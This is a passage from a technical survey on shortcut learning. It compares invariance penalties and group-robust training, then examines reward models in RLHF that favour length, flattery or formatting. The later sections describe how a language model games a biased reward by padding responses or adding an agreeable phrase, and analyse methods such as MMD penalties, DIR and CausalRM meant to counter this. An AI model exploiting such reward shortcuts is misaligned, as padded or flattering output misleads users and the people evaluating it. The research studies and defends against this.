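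The shortcut can also raise the error. If s is c₁ − 0.5c₂, the indirect weight is −0.25 and the error rises to 1.56. The paper proves that removing the shortcut always helps if the label and the shortcut depend on different core features, and the test features are uncorrelated with equal variance. More varied training data would eliminate this kind of loss, but not I(Y; Z | C).

A wrong penalty adds a loss that more data cannot remove. On the anti-causal running example, a strong marginal penalty raises the squared error from 0.265 to 0.905, an increase equivalent to 0.614 nats. Ignoring Z accounts for 0.318 nats of this, and the remaining 0.3 or so comes from using Z in reverse to cancel a legitimate association.

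### When base rates differ between groups

For classifiers, Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give a lower limit on the cost of marginal independence. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, meaning the shares of positive labels in the groups with Z = 0 and Z = 1. If a classifier's predictions are independent of Z, its error rates in the two groups satisfy

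error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

The proof starts from the error rate within a group, which is at least the gap between the group's share of positive labels and its share of positive predictions, because each unit of difference between the two counts requires an error. Marginal independence gives both groups the same share r of positive predictions. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |p₀ − r| + |p₁ − r|, which is at least |p₀ − p₁|.

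In the chest X-ray data of Makar and colleagues, 90% of women and 10% of men had pneumonia. A classifier that satisfies marginal independence predicts pneumonia at the same rate for both sexes, so its error rates for women and men must add up to at least 80%, and at least one of them must be 40% or more, even if the images show the diagnosis perfectly. Average accuracy can hide this because women make up only a quarter of the data. For example, a classifier that is right about every man but predicts pneumonia for only 10% of women satisfies marginal independence and is wrong for 80% of women, yet its overall error rate is 20%.

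If the requirement is relaxed to let the shares of positive predictions differ by δ, the same argument lowers the limit to |p₀ − p₁| − δ.

Conditional independence has no such limit, because a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates are. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates the bound and aims instead for equal error rates across groups, which a perfect classifier also has.

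Whether the loss is avoidable depends on the causal structure. The X-rays are anti-causal, so a conditional penalty avoids it, as does reweighting to equalise the base rates. For causal data with confounding, marginal independence is the correct condition and the loss is unavoidable, because the core feature is then independent of Z and cannot determine a label that is correlated with Z. In the earlier confounded example, where ignoring Z raised the error from 0.11 to 0.75, the loss is 0.96 nats.

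### How much shifted data justifies a penalty

The benefit of a penalty depends on how often the correlation will differ from the one in training. The table gives the squared error for the running example under the gradient penalty. The last column assumes that the correlation is reversed in 17% of the deployment data.

| Penalty strength | Weight on Z | Error in training | Error after reversal | Error with 17% reversed |
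|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.588 | 0.265 | 1.649 | 0.500 |
| λ = 1 | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.802 | 0.425 |
| λ = 10 | 0.037 | 0.471 | 0.533 | 0.481 |
| No use of Z | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If q is the share of reversed data, the unpenalised model has an average error of 0.265(1 − q) + 1.649q. This equals 0.5 at q = 0.17, so ignoring Z gives a lower average error than using it freely when more than about 17% of the data are reversed.

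But a moderate penalty does better than either extreme at that point. Minimising the average error over λ gives

λ = 2.64q / (1 − 2q)

for any q below one half. The best λ is 0.33 when 10% of the data are reversed and 1.32 when 25% are. Only at 50%, where the average correlation is zero, does the formula call for ignoring Z completely. A developer who cannot estimate q may prefer to limit the worst case by ignoring Z.

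### Choosing λ without being misled

Ordinary validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, so with enough validation data, choosing the most accurate model leads to a penalty strength of λ = 0. Selecting λ therefore requires a criterion other than accuracy on such data.

Shifted validation data are the most direct solution, but developers seldom have them. If the validation set has shortcut labels and contains every combination of label and shortcut, developers can reweight it to estimate the error on data where the two are unrelated. They can also use the average accuracy over those combinations, or the accuracy on the worst one, called worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose which version of every model to keep, including models trained without shortcut labels, so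 all its results depend on having shortcut labels in the validation data.

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy guide when groups are small. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares tuning rules on a task designed so that no single model minimises both total loss and worst-group loss. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning for worst-group loss lowered it. With 260, tuning for worst-group loss gave some methods a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss did. The paper recommends tuning for total loss when data are scarce, but this is poor advice for a known shortcut, because on skewed data it favours models that keep the shortcut.

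The problem was severe in the tests by Delzer and Bender, whose validation sets mostly had two images in each rare combination. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 30% of a rare group classifies both images correctly 9% of the time. With two such groups, it gets all four images right 0.8% of the time, so a search over 1,000 equally bad models would find about eight with a perfect score. The gradient penalty along a concept direction has many settings to search, and Delzer and Bender suspect that simpler methods gave steadier results partly because there were fewer chances for a lucky score.

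Makar and colleagues use a rule with two steps:

1. Calculate the weighted MMD on each of several held-out parts of the data, and reject every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero in a t-test at the 5% level.
2. Among the remaining models, choose the one that performs best.

The first step is needed because a network can overfit the penalty, which makes its dependence on the shortcut look lower on the training data than on new data. On Waterbirds, this rule produced more robust models than standard selection, provided the validation measures used the weights.

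A model can also pass the first step because the test is too weak to detect its dependence on the shortcut. In the running example, a simple version of the rule tests the correlation between output and shortcut among examples with the same label. With 200 held-out examples, it typically rejects models with λ below about 3, and with 2,000 examples it rejects those below about 11. If the second step then picks the model with the lowest error on the training distribution, it chooses the weakest penalty that passes. That model's error after a reversal is about 0.61 with 200 examples and 0.53 with 2,000.

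The simplest MMD estimator, which Makar and colleagues describe, overestimates dependence in small samples, so a validation step that uses it may also reject good models.

### Collapse to a constant prediction

A model that always gives the same output does not depend on Z, so every penalty on dependence is zero for it. Very high values of λ can therefore produce such a model, as happened with the sentence pairs in the study by Veitch and colleagues.

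With an exact penalty, a constant prediction should not be the best solution if any useful predictor also has zero penalty. In the running example, 0.5C has zero gradient penalty and an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for a constant, so the constant is never the best solution. If a model collapses to a constant in practice, then probably the penalty also covers the core feature, Z affects every useful part of the input, or the penalty is estimated inaccurately.

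Estimation error alone can make the penalty large enough to favour a constant prediction. With ten examples per group and normally distributed outputs, the simplest estimate of MMD² is too high by 0.085 on average, which adds 0.85 to the loss when λ = 10. A constant prediction has no penalty, and its log loss is 0.69 if two labels are equally common, so its total loss would be lower than that of even a perfect classifier with outputs distributed this way.

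The selection rule can also make a failure look worse than it is. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested a penalty on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, from one run per setting. The second row adds the penalty to Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to the examples a first network got wrong.

| Base method | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 30 |
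|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.9 | 55.6 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 78.8 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 0.0 |

The result of zero came from the version of the network with the best average validation accuracy. Selecting the version with the best worst-group accuracy instead gave 73.9% at the same λ.

### Penalties compared with group-robust training

A developer who has shortcut labels can also use them without penalising dependence on the shortcut. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to whichever combination of label and shortcut has the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using data with equal numbers of examples from each combination.

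In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report how much such methods reduce accuracy. Their own method weights each training example by how closely it matches a reference set made up mainly of rare combinations. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of identity groups are the shortcut for predicting toxicity.

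| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3 / 62.6 | 94.9 / 47.7 | 92.1 / 58.6 |
| Group DRO | 92.7 / 90.6 | 92.6 / 89.3 | 89.9 / 69.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 97.0 / 90.2 | 90.6 / 80.7 | 92.0 / 58.0 |
| Optimal transport weights | 92.7 / 90.9 | 91.2 / 90.4 | 89.9 / 71.0 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by two to five points and raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 42 points. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy almost as much as Group DRO but lowered average accuracy by only 0.3 points, which suggests that most of Group DRO's loss in average accuracy there was avoidable.

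These figures depend on clean labels. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA. A likely reason is that mislabelled examples have high losses, which Group DRO concentrates on. Their own method still reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA, though it requires a validation set with correct labels and shortcut labels.

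Neither type of method is best on every dataset. Deng and colleagues tested a simple conditional penalty that grows with the squared distance, within each class, between the average features of examples with the shortcut and those without it. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. UrbanCars contains pictures of city and country cars, with the background and a nearby object as the two shortcuts.

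| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9 | 79.0 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary + penalty | 54.6 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 88.8 | 74.1 |
| Group DRO + penalty | 88.0 | 89.9 | 87.5 |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, Group DRO was clearly better than the penalty alone, and adding the penalty to it gained less than two points. The penalty did better on UrbanCars, but there the researchers chose each network by its average validation accuracy, which may have put Group DRO at a disadvantage. Adding the penalty to ordinary training lowered in-distribution accuracy on UrbanCars only slightly, from 97.5% to 96.4%.

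Penalties looked stronger on the small datasets of Delzer and Bender, who applied each method to the same trained networks. These are averages over their nine tests, using correct shortcut labels:

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| Projection | 75.2 | 47.9 |
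| Gradient penalty along a direction | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| Adding edited images | 84.1 | 63.4 |

The gradient penalty had a higher average group accuracy than Group DRO in eight of the nine tests. The exception was one version of a task to detect cancer in tissue images, where the shortcut was the hospital's colour tint. Group DRO raised average group accuracy there from 75.4% to 81.0%, while the penalty lowered it to 75.1%.

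The set-up put the two group-robust methods at a disadvantage. The networks often already classified the few rare training images perfectly, so those images produced almost no loss to learn from. Last-layer retraining works best on images the network has not seen, and Group DRO normally trains a network from the start. When the training set contains many of the rare examples, rebalancing alone can match the best penalties, as it did on the chest X-rays in Müller and Berens's benchmark.

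### Checking that the dependence has gone

A low penalty value on the training data is weak evidence that the model depends less on the shortcut, because training minimised that value. Swapping Z in the input and counting how many predictions change tests sensitivity more directly, provided the swap changes every copy of the shortcut.

Tests on shifted data should cover several correlations between the shortcut and the label, because testing only on data with the correlation reversed can mislead. In the running example, the model trained with the marginal penalty uses Z in reverse, so it would score higher on the reversed data than the model that ignores Z.

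If others will reuse or retrain the network, its internal features matter as well. Deng and colleagues replaced the last layer of each CelebA network and trained only the new layer on the original, skewed data. They also trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the frozen features. Always guessing "female" would be right about 61% of the time.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, original last layer | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer | Accuracy for gender |
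|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9 | 40.0 | 93.2 |
| Ordinary + penalty | 54.6 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 40.7 | 92.5 |
| Group DRO + penalty | 88.0 | 64.1 | 72.2 |

Group DRO had high worst-group accuracy, but its features still supported the shortcut almost as well as an ordinary network's. A new last layer trained on skewed data again did poorly on the worst group. With the penalty, the new layer reached 64.1%. Deng and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the original Group DRO classifier used gender. The relevant figure for someone who uses that classifier unchanged is 86.3%.

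The penalty also removed information that other tasks might need. With Group DRO, it lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting lipstick from 88.4% to 67.8% and heavy make-up from 85.5% to 70.2%. Both attributes are strongly correlated with gender in CelebA. Accuracy for narrow eyes, which are almost unrelated to gender, barely changed.

The protection also held only while the features were frozen. When Deng and colleagues trained every layer for 30 more epochs on the skewed data without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6% for the Group DRO network and 44.4% for the network previously trained with both Group DRO and the penalty.

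## Reward models that favour length, flattery or format

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. If r is the score, the usual loss for a pair is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. Developers then train a language model to write responses with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people tended to prefer longer responses in the training pairs, the reward model can learn length as a shortcut. The language model then learns to write longer responses, even when the extra words add nothing.

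A medical classifier's shortcut usually fails when someone uses the classifier on a new population. With a reward model that favours length, RLHF itself produces the shifted data, because the model being trained can raise its reward by padding responses without improving them. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The optimal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

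Suppose length Z is standard normal among the starting model's responses, and the reward contains a term bZ but is otherwise unrelated to length. The average length then rises by b/β standard deviations. With b = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the rise is two standard deviations, so a response of the new average length is longer than about 98% of the original ones. A preference for length that barely affects the ranking of ordinary pairs can therefore make the language model's responses much longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

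In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model they tested. An older model preferred verbose answers. Some newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, seem to have had the opposite bias.

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) in the response. ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and uses only the quality output in RLHF. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that ODIN and similar methods penalise the linear correlation between reward and length, so they can miss nonlinear dependence. For example, a reward that favours very short and very long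 responses over medium ones can have zero correlation with length.

### Matching rewards across values of the shortcut

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, replace the correlation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can detect any difference between two distributions. They sort responses into bins by the value of the shortcut, such as ranges of length, and minimise

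preference loss + λ × (sum of the MMDs between the reward distributions of every two bins).

The unconditional form compares all the responses in each bin. The conditional form makes the comparison separately for chosen and rejected responses.

The first test used 1,727 examples in which each prompt contained a question and the user's own answer, which was correct but hesitant. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20% probability. After RLHF, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with the plain reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

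These figures exaggerate the difference between the models. If every response had the same independent chance p of containing the phrase, the share of prompts where all 50 responses contained it would be p⁵⁰, and the three results would correspond to p = 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8%. Prompts probably differ, so the phrase may have become much rarer than this suggests, but a result of 19.78% could mean that anywhere from about 20% to 98% of responses contain it. The phrase was also true, since the user's answer was correct. The test therefore measures how consistently a model uses the phrase, and a model could pass it and still flatter users who are wrong.

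### Which form fits the causal graph

In Wang and colleagues' causal graph, the shortcut affects the response, and the response affects people's preference through its true quality. The shortcut also affects the preference directly, because people are biased. The preference is therefore a common effect of the shortcut and the core part of the response. By the reasoning behind Veitch and colleagues' theorem, the core part is independent of the shortcut over all responses but not among the chosen ones, so the graph supports only the unconditional form. Wang and colleagues add the conditional form anyway, because the language model's task is to produce responses like the chosen ones.

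The conditional form can penalise even a reward model that measures quality perfectly. If two responses differ in quality and length by independent standard normal amounts, and people choose the response with the higher total of quality plus half of length, the chosen response is ahead in quality by 0.55 on average when it is longer and by 1.01 when it is shorter. This is because a shorter response has to be better to win. Among chosen responses, a perfect quality score would therefore be associated with length, which the conditional form penalises.

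Yet the conditional form did far better in the flattery test, probably because the data did not follow the published graph. The researchers added the phrase after they knew which response was chosen, so the label affected the shortcut. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% were chosen, compared with 20% of those without it. A perfect reward model would therefore give responses with the phrase higher scores on average, and the unconditional form would penalise the model for this. The conditional form would not, because the phrase was random among chosen responses.

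The second test used real preferences from the Alpaca dataset, with length as the shortcut. Wang and colleagues trained many language models with different penalty strengths and RLHF settings, and compared them with models trained on a plain reward minus a length penalty. Both forms of the MMD penalty gave a better trade-off between length and win rate against the starting model. When the reward models ranked 50 responses to each prompt, those trained with a larger λ placed shorter responses higher. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reduced length bias. But a reward independent of length would not tend to rank short responses first, so a strong penalty may also have overcorrected.

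### Less bias but lower accuracy

In the third test, the language model classified reviews as positive or negative. The correct word was the chosen response and the other word the rejected one. Wang and colleagues selected the training reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. The table averages the results for three concepts in each dataset. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, followed by the size of the bias, which is zero if mentioning the concept does not affect the prediction.

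| Reward model | Restaurants (Yelp) | Films (IMDB) | Shoes (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.1 / 13.9 | 73.9 / 18.2 | 67.0 / 9.9 |
| Unconditional penalty | 97.7 / 3.8 | 88.0 / 11.7 | 65.3 / 2.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 98.6 / 0.6 | 57.6 / 6.2 | 82.4 / 1.8 |

On the film reviews, the conditional form cut the bias to a third but lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 57.6%. Low bias means little at that accuracy, because a classifier that gives every review the same label also has no bias. The unconditional form reduced the bias less but raised accuracy to 88.0%. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this trade-off to future work.

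The conditional form reduced the bias more on all three datasets, and the format of the task may explain why. A reward model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores "positive" 1 and "negative" 0 when a review mentions food, and does the reverse otherwise. Each review appears once with each word, so half of the scores are 1 whether or not the review mentions food, and the unconditional penalty is zero. The conditional penalty is above zero because the chosen word's score varies with whether the review mentions food. Reviews that don't mention food are all negative, so the chosen word always scores 1, but some reviews that mention food are also negative, and for these the chosen word scores 0.

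The plain model's 70% accuracy on restaurant reviews is surprisingly low, given that the same language model reached 98% with either penalty. Its training may have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. If so, the table overstates the penalties' effect.

Wang and colleagues' last test was for discrimination. They took 35,567 examples that mentioned demographic groups from a public preference dataset and sorted them into 60 bins. They then measured how much age, race and gender affected the language model's answers to questions such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect was 0.121 with the plain reward model, 0.084 with the conditional form and 0.058 with the unconditional one, and the penalty hardly changed the overall quality of responses, as judged by GPT-4. But when questions only hinted at a person's gender, the conditional form raised gender's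 effect from 0.181 to 0.264. Using so many bins makes the MMD hard to estimate, since a batch of 128 responses would contain only about two for each bin.

### Penalising information about which response is longer

Li and colleagues use mutual information instead of MMD in a method called DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models). They define the shortcut for a pair of responses instead of for each response. For length, the shortcut label b is 1 if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and 0 otherwise, because predicting an exact number of tokens from the network's activations would be very difficult. The penalty applies to Δh, the difference between the network's last hidden states for the two responses:

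total loss = preference loss + λ × CLUB(Δh; b).

CLUB is the upper bound on mutual information described in the earlier section. Pengyu Cheng, who led that work, also co-wrote DIR.

One training step runs as follows:

1. The reward model computes Δh for a batch of pairs.
2. A small classifier with two layers takes one or more updates to predict b from Δh.
3. The program uses this classifier to calculate CLUB for the batch.
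4. The reward model takes one update to lower the total loss.

The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front of CLUB, so minimising it as printed would increase the information about length. The paper's derivation gives a plus sign, as above, and the experiments probably used one, because the correlation between reward and length fell as λ rose. Training took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for a plain reward model, and used little extra memory.

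The DIR penalty that Li and colleagues describe is conditional, although they derive it from the overall information between prediction and shortcut. Δh is always the chosen response minus the rejected one, so every pair used to compute the penalty has the same label. DIR therefore has the same weakness as the conditional MMD. In the calculation above, the chosen response's lead in quality was 0.55 or 1.01 depending on which response was longer, so DIR would penalise even a perfect measure of quality because it would carry information about b.

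Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty compares bins of the shortcut, and its conditional form never compares chosen responses with rejected ones. Li and colleagues instead describe it as matching the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, which would destroy the reward model. They also object that MMD is too restrictive because it can merge the scores of groups that truly differ. This objection applies to the unconditional form if long responses are better on average than short ones. It also applies to DIR, since mutual information is zero only if Δh has the same distribution for both values of b. Li and colleagues did not test the MMD penalty because its code was not public.

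### How well DIR works

To study length bias, Li and colleagues trained reward models on 80,000 preference pairs. On RM-Bench, a set of test questions for reward models, DIR modestly reduced the correlation between reward and length, from 0.533 for a plain reward model to 0.468. The chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a simple preference for length in those data cannot explain the plain model's bias. That bias may come from the pretrained language model or from other features that go with length.

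RM-Bench also shows the effect of a stronger penalty. The better answer is plainer in style than the worse one in its hard pairs and more elaborate in its easy pairs. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on both. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ALBM (Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation) is an earlier method that separates length from the reward, then adds it back by an amount that depends on the question.

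| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBM | 47.9 | 71.5 | 90.3 |
| DIR, λ = 1 | 47.9 | 73.6 | 88.9 |
| DIR, λ = 10 | 64.4 | 71.3 | 74.9 |

With λ = 1, the gap between easy and hard pairs was 41 points, almost as large as for ALBM, so the model still relied heavily on style. With λ = 10, the gap was 10 points. Li and colleagues nevertheless chose λ = 1 for their main experiments because it gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Accuracy dropped sharply at λ = 10. This may be the selection problem from the previous section, because the data used to choose λ may contain the same shortcut.

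RLHF with DIR raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2%, while the other reward models gave between 61.4% and 63.9%. About three-quarters of DIR's gain came from TriviaQA, on which most of the other reward models also produced large gains. Average response length fell from 754 tokens to 679. The DIR-trained model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 19.7%, compared with 13.2% for the best of the other methods.

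To test flattery, Li and colleagues added the phrase Wang and colleagues had used to some pairs in another dataset. They measured how often each reward model preferred the better response, first on the original test pairs and then with the phrase added to the worse response. The table gives both accuracies for models trained with the phrase in 80% of pairs. InfoRM is an earlier method that compresses the hidden representation without targeting any particular shortcut.

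| How often the phrase was in the chosen response | Plain | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |
| 50% | 86.3 → 85.3 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 86.2 → 90.3 |
| 30% | 82.3 → 90.7 | 89.5 → 91.9 | 88.0 → 92.2 |

In the first row, where the phrase was a sign of the better response, adding it to the worse one lowered the plain model's accuracy by 6.7 points and DIR's by only 1.0. A model that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy before and after in every row. In the other two rows, however, adding the phrase to the worse response raised DIR's accuracy by about four points, so DIR had learned to penalise the phrase, even when it was equally common in chosen and rejected responses during training.

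For format, a small number of biased examples was enough to create a strong preference. Li and colleagues added pairs of responses that were identical except that one used bold type or a list, and labelled that one as better. These pairs made up about 2% of the training data, yet the plain reward model then preferred bold type 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Deleting the biased examples worked about equally well, at 49.0% and 52.5%, but lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench by 4 to 8 points. That drop is surprising, since the deleted 2% of the data was all misleading, and it may partly reflect variation between training runs.

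DIR can also reduce reliance on two shortcuts at once, with a separate classifier and penalty for each. In one test, the correlation between reward and length was 0.481 for the plain model, 0.424 with a penalty on length alone and 0.445 with penalties on length and flattery. When the worse response contained the planted phrase, accuracy was 82.6% for the plain model, 88.6% with a penalty on flattery alone and 84.4% with both. Each penalty had less effect when combined with the other, but overall accuracy on RM-Bench was highest with both.

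### Splitting the representation without naming a shortcut

The methods of Wang and Li require someone to name the shortcut. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with a method called CausalRM. It turns the network's hidden state for each response into two lists of numbers, a "causal" part with 128 and a "non-causal" part with 512, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. Training adds four terms to the preference loss:

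- a penalty on the amount of information in the causal part
- the same kind of penalty on the non-causal part
- the error in reconstructing the hidden state from both parts together
- an adversary that predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part, with gradient reversal, so that training removes whatever helps it

This loss separates features by whether they predict preferences, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from a core feature when both predict them. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the adversary removes length from the non-causal part, and the reconstruction term then favours storing it in the causal part. Only the limit on information in the causal part discourages this, and that limit applies to core features too. As the first section showed, two different causal processes can produce the same training data, so no method that uses only those data can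 identify which features are causes.

Even so, CausalRM did well in tests of two known shortcuts. To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and measured the standard deviation of the average reward across groups. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for a reward model with the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. Several other reward models gave longer solutions clearly lower rewards, the opposite of the usual bias.

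For flattery, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. In the test data, each response had a 30% chance of starting with the phrase. The table gives the reward models' accuracy in per cent. The "new" columns are averages over datasets that differ from the training data.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Mathematics, new | Dialogue with phrase | Dialogue with phrase, new |
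|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD penalty | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

The plain model relied on the phrase almost completely. Its accuracy was 70.6% when trained and tested on dialogue without the phrase. If the phrase appeared independently in the two responses, exactly one response contained it in 42% of the test pairs. A model that always chose that response, and kept its normal accuracy on the other pairs, would score about 62%, slightly better than the plain model did with the phrase present. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points compared with training and testing without the phrase.

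The adversary contributed to both results. Without it, the variation of reward with length rose from 0.03 to 0.13, and accuracy on the dialogue with the phrase fell by 3.3 points. The experiments do not show how removing predictive information from one part keeps a predictive phrase out of the other. CausalRM also improved the language model trained with RLHF, whose final answers to the mathematics problems were correct 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% with the plain reward model.

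### When longer answers are better

The main objection to all these penalties is that a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. Length then affects preference through quality, as in Veitch and colleagues' example of the enthusiastic reviewer who writes in more detail. Making the reward independent of length removes this legitimate effect along with the bias.

Suppose C is the useful content of a response and Z is its length, both standard normal, with a correlation of 0.6 because longer responses have room for more content. Quality depends only on content, but people's ratings follow C + 0.5Z. The table compares three rewards. The middle column shows how often each one ranks two random responses correctly by content, and the last column shows how much the reward changes if padding makes a response one standard deviation longer.

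| Reward | Correct rankings | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty: C + 0.5Z | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| Independent of length: C − 0.6Z | 79.5% | −0.6 |
| No direct effect of length: C | 100% | 0 |

The reward that is independent of length ranks ordinary responses worse than the biased one does, because it scores the content of each response relative to the average for its length. A thorough long answer and a thin short one can therefore get the same score. The independent reward still has an advantage in RLHF, because the language model can't raise its score by padding. The ideal reward is associated with length but does not depend directly on it once the content is fixed.

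*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two earlier remedies for length bias, balancing the lengths in the training data and using separate outputs for length and quality, both reduced the correlation between reward and length. However, they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer response. Rubrics, the lists of criteria that developers sometimes use instead of a reward model, can also favour longer responses. In one set of rubrics, criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses met more of them. Whether that is a bias depends on whether users want everything on the list.

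The methods deal with the objection in different ways:

- A fixed charge per token treats useful detail and padding alike. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lowered the language model's average accuracy from 62.8% to 61.4%.
- The unconditional MMD penalty removes the whole association between reward and length, as in the middle row of the table. A smaller λ keeps some of the legitimate effect, but also some of the bias.
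- The conditional MMD penalty and DIR allow chosen responses to be longer on average than rejected ones, but they still penalise any association between quality and length among pairs with the same label. With λ = 10, DIR lost 14 points on the easy pairs, where the more elaborate answer was the better one.
- CausalRM has no term that targets length, so it can keep a legitimate effect. For the same reason, it offers no guarantee against an illegitimate one.
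- ALBM comes closest to addressing the objection directly, because it restores a reward for length when the question calls for a long answer. This requires a reliable judgement about which questions do.

In CausalRM's mathematics test, length has no bearing on whether a solution is correct, and the planted phrases add nothing to a response. Good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how well a penalty handles shortcuts that are partly legitimate.

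Matched pairs could separate the two effects of length. If two responses have the same content and differ only in wordiness, any difference in reward is a direct effect of length, and training can penalise that difference without changing how the model rewards content. Wang and colleagues consider such pairs very hard to make, because shortening a response from 100 words to 50 usually removes content. Fein and colleagues used pairs in which a concise and a verbose response give the same correct answer. They used these pairs to derive a direction in the reward model's activations, similar to the concept directions described earlier, and corrected the reward with it after training. In a controlled setting where each answer was either right or wrong, the correction reduced the length biases without lowering accuracy.

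Tests of reward models need to detect both a bias towards length and an overcorrection against it. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test set of real pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the rejected one was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. Using real pairs avoids artificial phrases and rewritten responses. However, a reward model that always favoured the shorter response would get a perfect score, so the set can reveal a bias towards length but not an overcorrection. Detecting an overcorrection would take a second set of pairs in which people preferred the longer response because it contained more.
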